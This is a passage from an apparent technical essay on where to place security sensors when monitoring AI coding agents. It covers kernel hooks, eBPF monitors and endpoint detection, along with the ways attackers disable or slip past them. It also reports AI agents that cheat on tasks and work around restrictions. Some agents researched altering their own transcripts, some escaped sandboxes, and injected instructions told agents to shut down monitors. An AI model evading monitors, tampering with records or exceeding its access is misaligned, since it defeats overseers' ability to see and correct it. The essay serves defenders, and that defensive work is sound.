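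Other faults were unrelated to timing. Janus kept its own record of a program's open connections but did not account for one way of changing them, so the record could be wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and others reviewed it, yet the error survived for several years. Janus also resolved file paths itself and got some wrong, much as the command gates that Li tested misread shell commands. Garfinkel also warned that a process may reach a file indirectly, by obtaining an open file from another process or getting a system service to read the file on its behalf. A monitor that checks only the obvious calls will miss both.

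Security companies kept using the technique. *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (Edge, 2007) reported that security researcher Robert Watson had demonstrated, on many systems, exploitable races in software that intercepts system calls. Well-behaved Linux software was not affected, but some other free operating systems encouraged the practice.

Janus solved the problem of changing text by copying the text into kernel memory before checking it and making the kernel use that copy. About a quarter of its kernel module was code for this purpose alone. Janus also had the kernel resolve file names instead of resolving them itself.

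A more general fix is to run the check later, once the kernel has worked out which object the request refers to. Watson's article *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (2013) describes how FreeBSD, a relative of Unix, does this when a program writes to a file. The kernel finds the file before the check and holds a lock on it during both the check and the write, so no other process can exploit the interval between them. Linux's security-module hooks run at similar points. Argus uses these hooks for every action it might block, because they receive the kernel's own copy of the target. It uses tracepoints for most actions it only records.

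By design, the FreeBSD check doesn't receive the data that the program is writing, because that data is still in the program's memory and could change during the check. A hook like this can reliably identify which file a process is about to change, but not what the process is writing there.

Some newer kernel interfaces let a program submit many file and network requests without making a separate system call for each. Sensors that watched only system calls could therefore miss some of these requests. Defenders have closed this gap by hooking the checks that the requests still go through or by turning the interfaces off.

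Refusing a system call can also cause harm. Garfinkel found several common programs that tried to give up administrator rights but, when a monitor blocked the attempt, ignored the refusal and kept running with those rights. Allowing such requests or stopping the program is safer.

A gate in the kernel may also have to wait for a decision that an eBPF program can't make. When Argus has to consult its language model, the hook cancels the system call and suspends the process. If the program outside the kernel approves the call, the process resumes, the kernel repeats the call and the hook lets it through. If no answer comes in time, Argus kills the process. If the outside program stops running, suspended processes stay suspended.

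### Learning what is normal

To find signs of trouble in a record of system calls, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed learning the normal order of a program's calls and looking for departures from it. Their method moves a short window along a recording of normal behavior and builds a database of which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then moves the window along a new recording and counts the pairs of calls that don't match the database.

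For a recording of *L* calls and a window that looks *k* calls ahead, the maximum number of mismatches is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2). In the paper's example, *L* is 8 and *k* is 3, so the maximum is 18. Changing one call produced four mismatches, or 22% of the maximum.

In the main test, the researchers sent 112 artificial messages of many kinds through sendmail, a mail program that ran with full administrator rights. The messages generated over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and new patterns almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Three successful attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly, produced a rate of 2.3%. A threshold low enough to catch the attack with the lowest rate would therefore have flagged that fault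 too.

The method ignores the details of each call, so opening a password file counts the same as opening a photograph. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account. *Mimicry attacks on host-based intrusion detection systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examined attacks that resemble the normal behavior of the program they exploit. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) replied that researchers had become too preoccupied with such attacks, and that false alarms and the range of attacks a detector covers matter just as much. Somayaji had helped develop the original method.

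This approach suits AI agents poorly, even without mimicry. Forrest and colleagues chose programs with administrator rights partly because those programs do a limited range of things, and they expected the order of calls to be stable because most programs' code doesn't change. But an agent's behavior depends on its prompt. Hernández and Lo Prete compare agents to interactive users, whose actions nobody can predict from the program they are using. The method may still suit the tools an agent starts, such as compilers, which make much the same system calls whoever runs them. It would help little with an interpreter running a script the agent has just written.

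### Rules about files and programs

Sysdig defines what an agent should not do. Hernández and Lo Prete describe four rules, which cover installing an agent, reading sensitive files, accessing an agent's settings folder from any outside program, and launching an agent with its safety controls switched off. The rules apply however the attack began, since a prompt injection and a malicious tool may both end with the agent reading the same private key.

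A kernel rule that names a file needs far fewer entries than the denylists that Chen and Lin studied. Every command that reads the file has to open it through the kernel, so one rule covers them all. A kernel rule that names a program lacks this advantage, because another program may do the same job.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a kernel monitor gains by covering indirect actions. The study used 38 rules from the instruction files of real coding projects, such as a rule against committing changes before running the tests. For each rule, an agent produced two sequences of actions that complied and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, another went through a script, and the third was inside a file that looked harmless. The paper's eBPF system, also called ActPlane, detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three monitors that checked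 tool calls detected 34 to 40%.

All the monitors did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call monitors caught almost none of the indirect ones. The overall gap between monitors therefore depends heavily on the share of violations that are indirect, which was two-thirds in this test. The gap would be smaller where agents rarely write and run scripts.

ActPlane's own errors came largely from translating a project's rules into kernel rules. A kernel rule has to specify what "run the tests" means in a particular project, and only 26.4% of the rules about observable actions in the 64 projects studied could be enforced without such context. In ActPlane, a language model reads the project and writes the kernel rule. Some kernel rules were too broad, and ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences. Others were too narrow, but detection rose to 94.7% after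 the model revised them once.

An agent also needs to be told why the kernel stopped it. When ActPlane reported which rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received only a refusal.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. Monitoring slows an agent less than a compiler because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

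### Ordinary calls and attempts to disable the monitor

Kernel events are much less informative when an attack consists of ordinary actions. Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus against prompt injections with each of four models controlling the agent. Argus also captures the user's request, so it has more information than the system calls alone provide. The table excludes 15 scenarios that targeted the monitor itself. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

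| Model | Successful attacks without Argus (of 111) | With Argus (of 111) | False alarms (of 43 harmless tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 49 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 41 | 12 |

Argus did best when the injected instruction led to something conspicuous, such as running the attacker's program. With GPT-5.1, all 15 such attacks succeeded without Argus and none succeeded with it. Argus did worst when the attack used file reads, searches and web requests, which the agent's real task also needed. In those three groups of attacks, 53 to 80% still succeeded against every model except Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted nearly all of them without Argus.

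Argus was much stronger on tamper resistance. In the 15 scenarios that the table omits, the injected instructions told the agent to find the monitor and shut it down, and no attempt succeeded with any of the four models. The part of Argus outside the kernel runs under a separate user account, and a kernel hook blocks signals from the agent's processes to any process outside the agent's process tree. An attacker might also flood the event buffer so that records are lost, but Argus blocks any action that needs approval if it can't record it. However, three of six attempts to exploit Argus's rules, rather than stop it, succeeded with every model except Opus.

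These protections depend on the kernel, its eBPF system and the privileged program that loads the sensor all being trustworthy, and on the agent not having gained kernel privileges. Cui and colleagues state this assumption for Agent-Warden. An attacker with kernel privileges can falsify the sensor's records. Argus similarly requires that the agent lack several administrative powers, so running an agent with full administrator rights removes much of the protection even before an attack begins.

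### What the kernel can't show

The kernel has no record of why a process acted. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a change to the scheduler's settings is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. A prompt injection takes effect inside the model, often on another company's servers, and the first local sign of it may be an ordinary file read.

Encryption hides most of what an agent sends. Programs normally encrypt messages in user mode, so the kernel receives the destination and the encrypted data. AgentLoupe and Argus get around this by attaching probes to the encryption library, as AgentSight does. That works only if the program uses a library the sensor can find. Kashyap and colleagues note that programs written in Go or Rust may have encryption built in, with no library function for the probes to attach to. Codex CLI is written in Rust, so a company that monitors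 it would need to check whether this method works.

System calls also reveal little about work inside a single process. A script may read a customer list, pick out a few names, disguise them and save the result, but the kernel records only a read and a write. These records don't show whether the second file contains anything from the first. Marking systems treat it as if it does, which is a problem with agents because everything passes through one central process. In Argus, once a command has read a password file and returned its output, the agent counts as exposed to the secret, and so does every command it starts for the rest of the session. Argus then has to use its language model to check any transmission to a destination that the user's request doesn't cover, including a routine download from an approved site.

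Agents increasingly act through remote services, and a sensor in the local kernel cannot record the effects of those actions. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a database, the deletion happens on the provider's machines. The local sensor records an encrypted exchange with the provider's address, which may look the same as a request to list the databases.

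## What the history of endpoint detection shows about sensor placement

Makers of security software for ordinary computers have chosen among the same sensor positions for decades, and they now use most of them at once. Their current products, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), record activity on each computer, send the records to a central system for analysis, and block some of what they recognize as attacks. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) credits Anton Chuvakin with coining the term in 2013, but some of the sensors in these products are much older.

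### How the sensors accumulated

Antivirus products began by scanning files for code already found in malware. A scan can stop a program before it runs, but only if there is a malicious file to scan. Karantzas and Patsakis describe attacks that leave no such file. The victim opens a harmless program, and the malicious work then happens in memory, often using Microsoft-signed tools that come with Windows. A file scanner will correctly find those tools genuine.

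Vendors therefore started to monitor what programs did as they ran. Most Windows programs send their requests to the kernel through a shared system library, which each process loads into its own memory. An EDR product can insert hooks there, so the vendor's code runs first whenever the program calls a function the vendor considers risky. The hook receives the details of the request and can block it. But it shares a process with the code it monitors, as AMSI does, so malicious code may be able to remove or avoid it. Uhlmann and Bousseaden, writing for the security company Elastic, call this approach "inherently fragile".

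An ordinary process cannot tamper with the kernel. Some vendors used to modify the kernel to intercept system calls, a technique prone to the timing faults that Garfinkel described. Microsoft then introduced Kernel Patch Protection, which guards the kernel's code against such changes. According to Elastic's *Kernel ETW is the best ETW*, this left vendors with a limited number of official places to attach their sensors. These include kernel callbacks, some of which can block an action.

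When Uhlmann and Bousseaden wrote, however, Microsoft offered no callbacks for several system calls that are very important in attacks on memory. For those calls, vendors used Event Tracing for Windows, which reports a small selection of security-relevant calls almost as they happen. The reports come from the kernel, so a process can't easily suppress them, but they arrive too late for security software to block the call. Uhlmann and Bousseaden said Elastic would "strongly prefer" callbacks that could block the calls.

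Event tracing is also limited because it was designed for troubleshooting. Elastic notes that many events record only failures, whereas defenders usually learn more from operations that succeeded. Microsoft had also documented only 116 of the 340 older kernel events that Elastic examined.

One record of an event can also be more trustworthy than another. The Windows kernel writes one record of new processes directly, while another passes through a user-mode service before reaching the log. Elastic points out that someone who controls the service could alter the second record but would need kernel privileges to interfere with the first.

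Another weakness is that each event may look innocent on its own. Central analysis, often done in the vendor's cloud, addresses this. Karantzas and Patsakis explain that EDR products gather events from many computers in one database and look for connections among them. This puts the analysis, and a copy of the evidence, on a machine that the attacker may not have reached, though it reveals nothing new about any individual computer. The disadvantage is that the product then depends on its connection to that machine.

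Vendors kept the older sensors as they added new ones. Cynet's *Inside Event Tracing for Windows* describes event tracing as a complement to kernel callbacks, AMSI and in-process monitoring. A hook can block a call that event tracing can only report, so a vendor that removed its hooks would lose a way to block calls, though an unreliable one.

### Hiding from a sensor and disabling it

Attackers responded to each addition. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of their methods. Until April 2026, it put most methods of avoiding detection under one heading, Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how that heading was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behavior, and Defense Impairment covers attacks on security controls.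 Stealth methods exploit a sensor's poor fidelity or the difficulty of interpreting its records, while Defense Impairment methods test its tamper resistance.

Four classes of evasion matter most for placement. In the first, malicious code disables a sensor running in the same process. In the second, a program sends requests straight to the kernel, bypassing the library that contains the hooks. Collecting events in the kernel counters both, because the kernel handles the request whichever way it arrives. Elastic describes kernel events as significantly harder to bypass than hooks. Attackers have since targeted these events too, and Trail of Bits' *ETW internals for security research and forensics* (2023) reports that malware authors have developed several techniques against event tracing.

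The third class is to stop the security service or block its updates and reporting. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists many recorded cases, including that of the ransomware group Akira. Windows counters this with protected processes, which it ranks by level. According to Elastic's *Protecting Windows protected processes*, a process at a lower level can't tamper with one at a higher level, so an attacker with administrator rights shouldn't be able to stop a protected service in the ordinary way. But the protection applies only to the process. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps defenses to ATT&CK's entries, notes that attackers may also disrupt update mechanisms, logging and event collection, and a protected process can still lose those.

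In the fourth class, an attacker gains kernel privileges through a legitimate, signed driver that has a flaw. text/plain's *Exploiting Vulnerable Drivers* (2026) explains that Windows requires every driver to be signed and that Microsoft signs one only after checking its origin and running it through a series of tests. These checks make a driver more robust, but they can't guarantee that it has no exploitable flaw. Once attackers run code in the kernel, they have the same privileges as the sensor there.

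Defenders respond with blocklists of drivers known to be dangerous. Elastic advertises more than 800 rules for vulnerable drivers in its product. A driver blocklist has the same problem as the command denylists that Chen and Lin studied, because it can't include a driver whose flaw nobody has reported. Some drivers are also awkward to block. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reports that someone with administrator rights could misuse a driver from Microsoft's antivirus product.

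If these measures fail, the only warning may be that a sensor stops reporting. MITRE's entry on *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) says preventive controls can't easily stop attackers from exploiting flaws in security software. It advises defenders to look for suspicious contact with a security product followed by crashes, restarts, unloaded drivers or gaps in the product's records. The central system has to raise this alert, since the product on the computer may no longer be able to.

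A silence alert works better for EDR than it would for AMSI, where a disabled check looks the same as an idle script engine. An EDR service can send a message at regular intervals even when nothing is happening, so a missing message may indicate that the service has been disabled. It may also mean only that somebody closed a laptop, and an attacker who disables one event source may leave the regular messages running. MITRE also lists attackers who falsify a security tool's display to make it appear to be working. Its older entry, *Impair Defenses*, recommends periodic checks that EDR products work as expected. The most convincing check is to perform a harmless action that the sensor should record and see whether the record arrives.

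### Attacks that went unrecorded and attacks that went unflagged

An EDR product can miss an attack because no sensor recorded it, or because a sensor recorded it and the analysis raised no alarm. Sensor placement can cause only the first kind of failure. Detection results alone don't show which kind occurred, so *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to measure first how much of an attack appears in the records, and then how much of that the product detects.

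Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven leading products in 2021 against four attack scenarios, each starting with a deceptive email. The products failed to prevent or log most of the attacks. They often kept no record of attacks they didn't block, which the researchers had not expected. Products that recorded part of an attack didn't always raise an alert, and the researchers warn that busy analysts may never investigate low-severity alerts.

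These results are good evidence that a skilled attacker could get past the products of the time, but they don't show how often attackers succeeded. Karantzas and Patsakis designed the attacks to attract as little attention as possible, and four scenarios can't represent everything a product might encounter. They also note that custom rules can change a product's performance considerably, and warn against using their results to choose what to buy.

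MITRE's evaluations provide a larger body of evidence. In each round, MITRE re-enacts the methods of known attack groups step by step on computers running vendors' products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 16,400 detections from the first four rounds, in which 37 vendors took part. A step is categorized as "None" if the product had a sensor on the computer but no data showing the event, and as "Telemetry" if the product recorded the event without flagging it as malicious. In higher categories, the product raised an alarm, with more or less explanation.

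Shen and colleagues use two ratios to measure what a product records separately from what it flags as malicious. Visibility is *V* = *Sᵥ*/*Sₜ*, where *Sₜ* is the number of attack steps and *Sᵥ* is the number the product recorded. Analytic coverage is *A* = *Sₐ*/*Sᵥ*, where *Sₐ* is the number of steps it flagged as malicious. Analytic coverage counts only recorded steps, so a product that fails to record a step isn't penalized for it twice.

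CrowdStrike's result in the 2020 evaluation shows why recording an action should be distinguished from flagging it. The company claimed 100% detection across the test's 20 steps. Those steps comprised 174 substeps, of which its product recorded 152 (87%). The product raised no alarm for 110 substeps. Missing data explains 22 of those, but the product had recorded the other 88.

Across all the products, judgment improved between 2020 and 2022, but average visibility barely changed. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the averages.

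| Average result | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps recorded | About 80% | About 80% |
| Recorded steps flagged as malicious | 69.8% | 85.5% |
| All steps not recorded | About 20% | About 20% |
| All steps recorded but not flagged | About 24% | About 12% |

By these estimates, unrecorded steps had become the larger problem by 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because MITRE used different attacks in the two rounds. Shen and colleagues found that in 2020 every product recorded the packing of stolen data into an archive, but in 2022 only one product in 30 did. The likely reason is that attackers can carry out the same technique in quite different ways. Most products recorded a larger share of the steps in 2022 than in 2020, and Shen and colleagues conclude that data collection is improving.

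The type of action determines which failure is more likely. In the 2020 round, products recorded 95% of the steps that collected email but flagged only 38% of those they recorded, because reading email is normal. They recorded only 43% of the steps that misused access tokens, the credentials that Windows attaches to a process, but flagged 81% of those they recorded. A better sensor would help detect token misuse, but products need more context to recognize email collection.

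Network activity was a more serious gap. Only about 40% of the products in the 2020 round recorded the attackers' encrypted channels or application protocols, while more than 80% recorded their other network techniques. Shen and colleagues infer that most products recorded connections but not what was sent over them. A kernel sensor has the same difficulty with encrypted traffic.

A product that records an attack may not stop it. In 2022, MITRE ran nine protection tests, in which products could block the attack. In the two easiest, 21 of 22 products did. In a test with only two steps, both of which copied system information, 12 did. Five of the 22 products didn't support Linux, and 9 of the other 17 blocked the attack in the only Linux test, although Shen and colleagues found that it resembled the Windows attacks and was about as visible.

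Shen and colleagues attribute some of the weaker results to missing context. Four of the protection tests had formed a single chain of events in the detection test, and when MITRE ran them separately, three had markedly lower blocking rates. The explanation is plausible, but the same tests also used stealthier methods, so they don't isolate the effect of context. There was also little sign of the expected benefit of central analysis, since the products did no better when the attackers reused the same tools on a second computer.

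The MITRE scores leave out false alarms, so a vendor could raise its analytic coverage by flagging more activity of every kind. Some detections also came late or only after a settings change during the test. In 2022, only four products needed neither extra time nor a settings change to detect techniques that depend closely on the local environment.

More recent studies look at the sensors separately from commercial products. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) lists 85 items that a Linux monitor should record, based on reports of real attacks and on ATT&CK. Auditd, the standard Linux audit tool, covered 49% of them. Auditbeat, Elastic's version adapted for security, covered 75%, and an academic eBPF-based tool covered 56%. The study reached 83.5% by combining existing monitors and collecting additional data.

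Auditd works at the kernel level, so these figures show that a well-placed sensor can still miss half of what a defender needs. Auditbeat extends the same tool and records 50% more items, because its makers knew what to look for. An unrecorded event may therefore mean that the sensor is in the wrong place, or that nobody configured it to record that kind of event. An operator should check the configuration before moving the sensor, because the configuration is easier to change.

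*APTInvestBench* (2026) measured how much of an attack an investigator could establish from different records. Records from both computers and the network gave sufficient evidence for 97.3% of the attack actions. Records from the computers alone were sufficient for 85.3%, so even a thorough set of endpoint sensors would leave about one action in seven without sufficient evidence. Network records alone were sufficient for 37.3%. Either source was enough by itself for 25.3% of the actions, so 60% depended on the computers' records and 12% on the network's.

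The study then had AI systems investigate the attacks and write reports. Of the actions that could be established with or without the network records, the reports cited enough evidence for only 27.5% when the systems had all the records and 25.9% when they lacked the network records. Although these totals are close, only 64.5% of the actions established with all the records were still established without the network records. One model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did better with less data, rising from 24.4% to 43.9%. Failure to find the relevant evidence in the records limited these systems more than gaps in the records did.

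### The outage of July 2024

The main argument against putting more security software in the kernel comes from an accident. In July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed an update to its security software that it had not tested properly, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). The faulty kernel driver update crashed 8.5 million PCs, according to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026).

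The outage shows how much damage a mistake in a kernel sensor can do, though it isn't evidence that kernel sensors detect less than others. Vendors have to update their products frequently because attacks change, and each update to a kernel component risks another failure. An operator has to weigh that risk against the harm from attacks that a less privileged sensor would miss.

### Security products outside the Windows kernel

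Microsoft brought security vendors together in September 2024, two months after the outage, and began work on the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025. According to Microsoft, security products would be able to run in user mode "just as apps do", which would make them more reliable and make recovery easier.

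The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Its interfaces let security products learn of events and block them. The first release covers files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which keeps track of Windows' internal objects. Windows has recovery mechanisms intended to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

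The platform moves the vendors' code out of the kernel, but Windows still gathers the events and enforces the decisions. This is close to the separation of recording from judging that Anderson's third requirement supports. Microsoft maintains one set of mechanisms for all vendors, instead of each vendor maintaining its own driver. A fault in those mechanisms could still affect every product that depends on them.

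Adoption has barely begun. Microsoft lists planned dates for eight vendors. Bitdefender's free antivirus product and Sophos Endpoint are due by the end of 2026. ESET and CrowdStrike plan to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft Defender will support the platform only as a preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan support in the first half of 2027. Cimpanu describes the change as a partial transition, in which the products will rely far less on kernel drivers but not necessarily abandon them.

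CrowdStrike, whose update caused the outage, says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that its customers already have. Bitdefender, more enthusiastically, calls it an alternative foundation outside the kernel. Both statements appear in Microsoft's announcement, where partners are unlikely to criticize the platform, so they are weak evidence of what vendors expect to lose.

Elastic, which isn't among the eight, stated its concerns more openly in its earlier work on event tracing. It wanted to block dangerous system calls as they happened, but Microsoft offered only reports after the fact. The new platform allows blocking, which answers part of that complaint. But Microsoft's list of covered areas, which may not be complete, doesn't mention network traffic or the memory operations that led vendors to event tracing. A vendor that gave up its driver today might lose some of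 its coverage of those areas.

Vendors would also lose some independence. A security company with its own driver can add a sensor within Windows's limits, but on the platform it has to wait for Microsoft to provide the event. Microsoft sells a competing product, Defender, and Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved the major security companies in the design partly to avoid accusations of favoring Defender.

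Tamper resistance depends largely on how well Windows protects the part of the product that now runs in user mode. Protected processes should keep out an attacker who has only administrator rights. An attacker who reaches the kernel through a flawed driver could interfere with either design, and a Windows computer still needs many other drivers for its hardware after security vendors' drivers are removed.

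## How far the malware record applies to AI agents

The histories of AMSI and EDR describe contests between security companies and human intruders. Applying them to AI agents takes an argument by analogy:

1. Intruders defeated the sensors they could reach.
2. An agent can reach the same sensors.
3. Therefore agents will defeat those sensors too.

The history supports the claim about intruders, although many of them only copied methods that others had published. But besides having access to the sensors, intruders wanted to stay hidden and knew, or could find out, which sensors were monitoring them. An agent without that motive or knowledge may not disable a sensor even if it can.

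### Whether an agent has a reason to evade

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. An operator can decide where to place a sensor by asking whether getting past it would help the agent with what it is doing, without knowing whether the agent wants anything.

An agent that makes an honest mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder out of overeagerness, gains nothing by hiding it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. The site labels 43% of them as "overeagerness" and 17% as destructive actions, compared with 6.6% as unauthorized access and 1.2% as tampering with tests. (A report can have several labels.) However, nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the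 labels. The collection would also miss any misbehavior that an agent concealed successfully, because users can report only what they notice.

The analogy with malware is closest for prompt injection, because a human intruder is working through the agent and has the usual reasons to avoid detection. How often such attacks succeed depends on the model and on the attacker's persistence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, since succeeded by version 5.2, includes tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. With 15 tries, an attacker using methods from public competitions had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with between 24 and 53% against most models from other developers.

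The result was much worse in a tougher test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it 200 times on each of them. It succeeded in 57% of attempts without Anthropic's injection probes and 13% with them. Real attackers rarely know their target so well. But every success without the probes was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking. An operator who chooses a model for its resistance to injection may be relying on a less resistant one for part of the work.

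Even without an attacker, an agent may also hit a restriction that stops it from finishing its task. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored, always to achieve some version of the user's goal, and found no long-term strategic evasion of oversight. At that rate, a company with a million completions a day could still have up to 100 cases a day. If a completion is a single reply from the model, the share of whole sessions affected would be higher. The figure also leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

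Other models may behave quite differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. That is nearly 80 times the lowest rate, so a single figure for all AI agents would mean little.

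Cheating in these tests doesn't necessarily involve a monitor. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The cheating rates measure how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut, which is related to evading a sensor but different from it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, with no clear trend by capability. These evaluations ask models to hack within set limits, so they are quite different from office work. One particularly persistent model set off a security alert with its attempts at a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

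The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI questioned them afterward. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An agent that considers a shortcut legitimate has little reason to hide it, which makes it easier to monitor, but it won't report the shortcut as a violation.

An agent's behavior also changes with what it reads, whereas most malware has a purpose fixed by its author. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejection was a weak deterrent, since 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. If agents share a work log, a blocked attempt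 recorded there may give the next agent the idea. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a team.

The most direct evidence that agents may tamper with records of their own behavior comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved the task and might fail them for it. A hacking evaluation encourages this sort of thinking more than routine coding does, but no outsider had to tell these agents to interfere with the evidence.

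### What an agent can reach

An intruder usually has to break in, and then often needs administrator rights to disable a protected sensor, whereas an agent starts inside the system with its user's rights. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Michael Sentonas, the president of CrowdStrike, said most agents have an "overprivileged identity" and too many inherit a person's permissions. Unless the user is an administrator, those permissions normally let the agent change session records and personal hook settings, but not a kernel sensor or a protected service.

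Intruders tamper with sensors because a security team that notices them will throw them out. An agent may have no need to, because its file reads can pass as routine work. It seldom needs more access than it has been given, so it can do serious damage while every sensor keeps working. An operator guided only by the history of tampering could spend too much effort protecting the sensor and too little deciding what the agent is permitted to do.

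The operator of an AI agent has one large advantage over a company defending itself against malware. The company can't choose where an intruder will appear, but somebody selects the agent's machine, account and tools before it starts. The operator therefore largely decides whether the agent can reach a given sensor. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it", and in the same talk he put enforcement "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning".

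Few companies use this advantage fully. Columbus cites a July 2026 VentureBeat survey in which only 18% of 116 companies isolated their highest-risk agents. The sample is small, but the result fits the common practice of running a coding agent directly on a developer's laptop.

Isolation can also fail. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies. In a milder case, one of Anthropic's testing partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, and has since fixed the flaw. Such failures weaken the operator's advantage but don't remove it, because an agent that has to escape first has more to do, and more chances to be noticed, than one that starts with access to the sensor's files.

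### What an agent can learn about its monitoring

A model may have learned a good deal about security monitoring in training. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on public web pages, with a cutoff of June 2026, so the training data probably included much of the published research on AMSI and EDR. Product manuals describe which hooks fail open, and open-source monitors such as Prempti publish their default rules. AI laboratories' safety reports can be another source. Anthropic's public, partly redacted *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models, including the monitoring's limitations. It appeared in August, too late for Fable 5.1's training data, but later models may be trained on it and an agent with web access could read it.

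The agent can learn about its situation from the computer it runs on, since with its user's rights it can usually read the agent program's settings and list the running processes. It also learns from refusals. In the ActPlane tests, telling an agent which rule it had broken greatly improved compliance, but the same explanation shows a hostile agent where the boundary is. Explaining refusals is still worthwhile for most operators, because honest agents will run into the rules far more often than hostile ones.

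Malware authors can install a security product on a spare computer and test against it for as long as they like. An agent in a single session has fewer tries, and a working sensor may record each one. If the analysis runs on another machine, the agent can't inspect it, so it may know that a sensor exists without knowing what will raise an alarm.

An agent that doesn't know how it is monitored may guess wrongly and still damage the evidence that investigators need. The agents that METR studied were wrong about the scorer and looked into altering their records anyway.

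Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. The analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a substantive choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Recognizing a test is different from detecting a live monitor, but if models behave better when they think they are being tested, the cheating rates measured in tests are too low. Monitoring of real use, like Anthropic's, should suffer less from this problem.

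Some models may also be better able to act on what they know. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

The malware analogy therefore holds best for a hijacked agent. Operators should expect it to attack any sensor within its reach, because a human intruder is giving the instructions. For an agent acting on its own, "will defeat" is too strong. There is good evidence that agents occasionally try to get around restrictions, at rates that depend on the model and the setting, but little evidence so far of sustained efforts to defeat monitoring in everyday work. Operators still can't rule out such efforts, because successful ones would leave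 few traces.

### Normal work that looks like an attack

In one respect, agents are harder to watch than malware. EDR products detect unknown malware by its suspicious behavior, such as a document editor starting a shell. But a coding agent routinely starts shells, downloads software, runs programs nobody has run before and keeps an encrypted connection open to a distant server. Developers and many of their ordinary tools also do these things.

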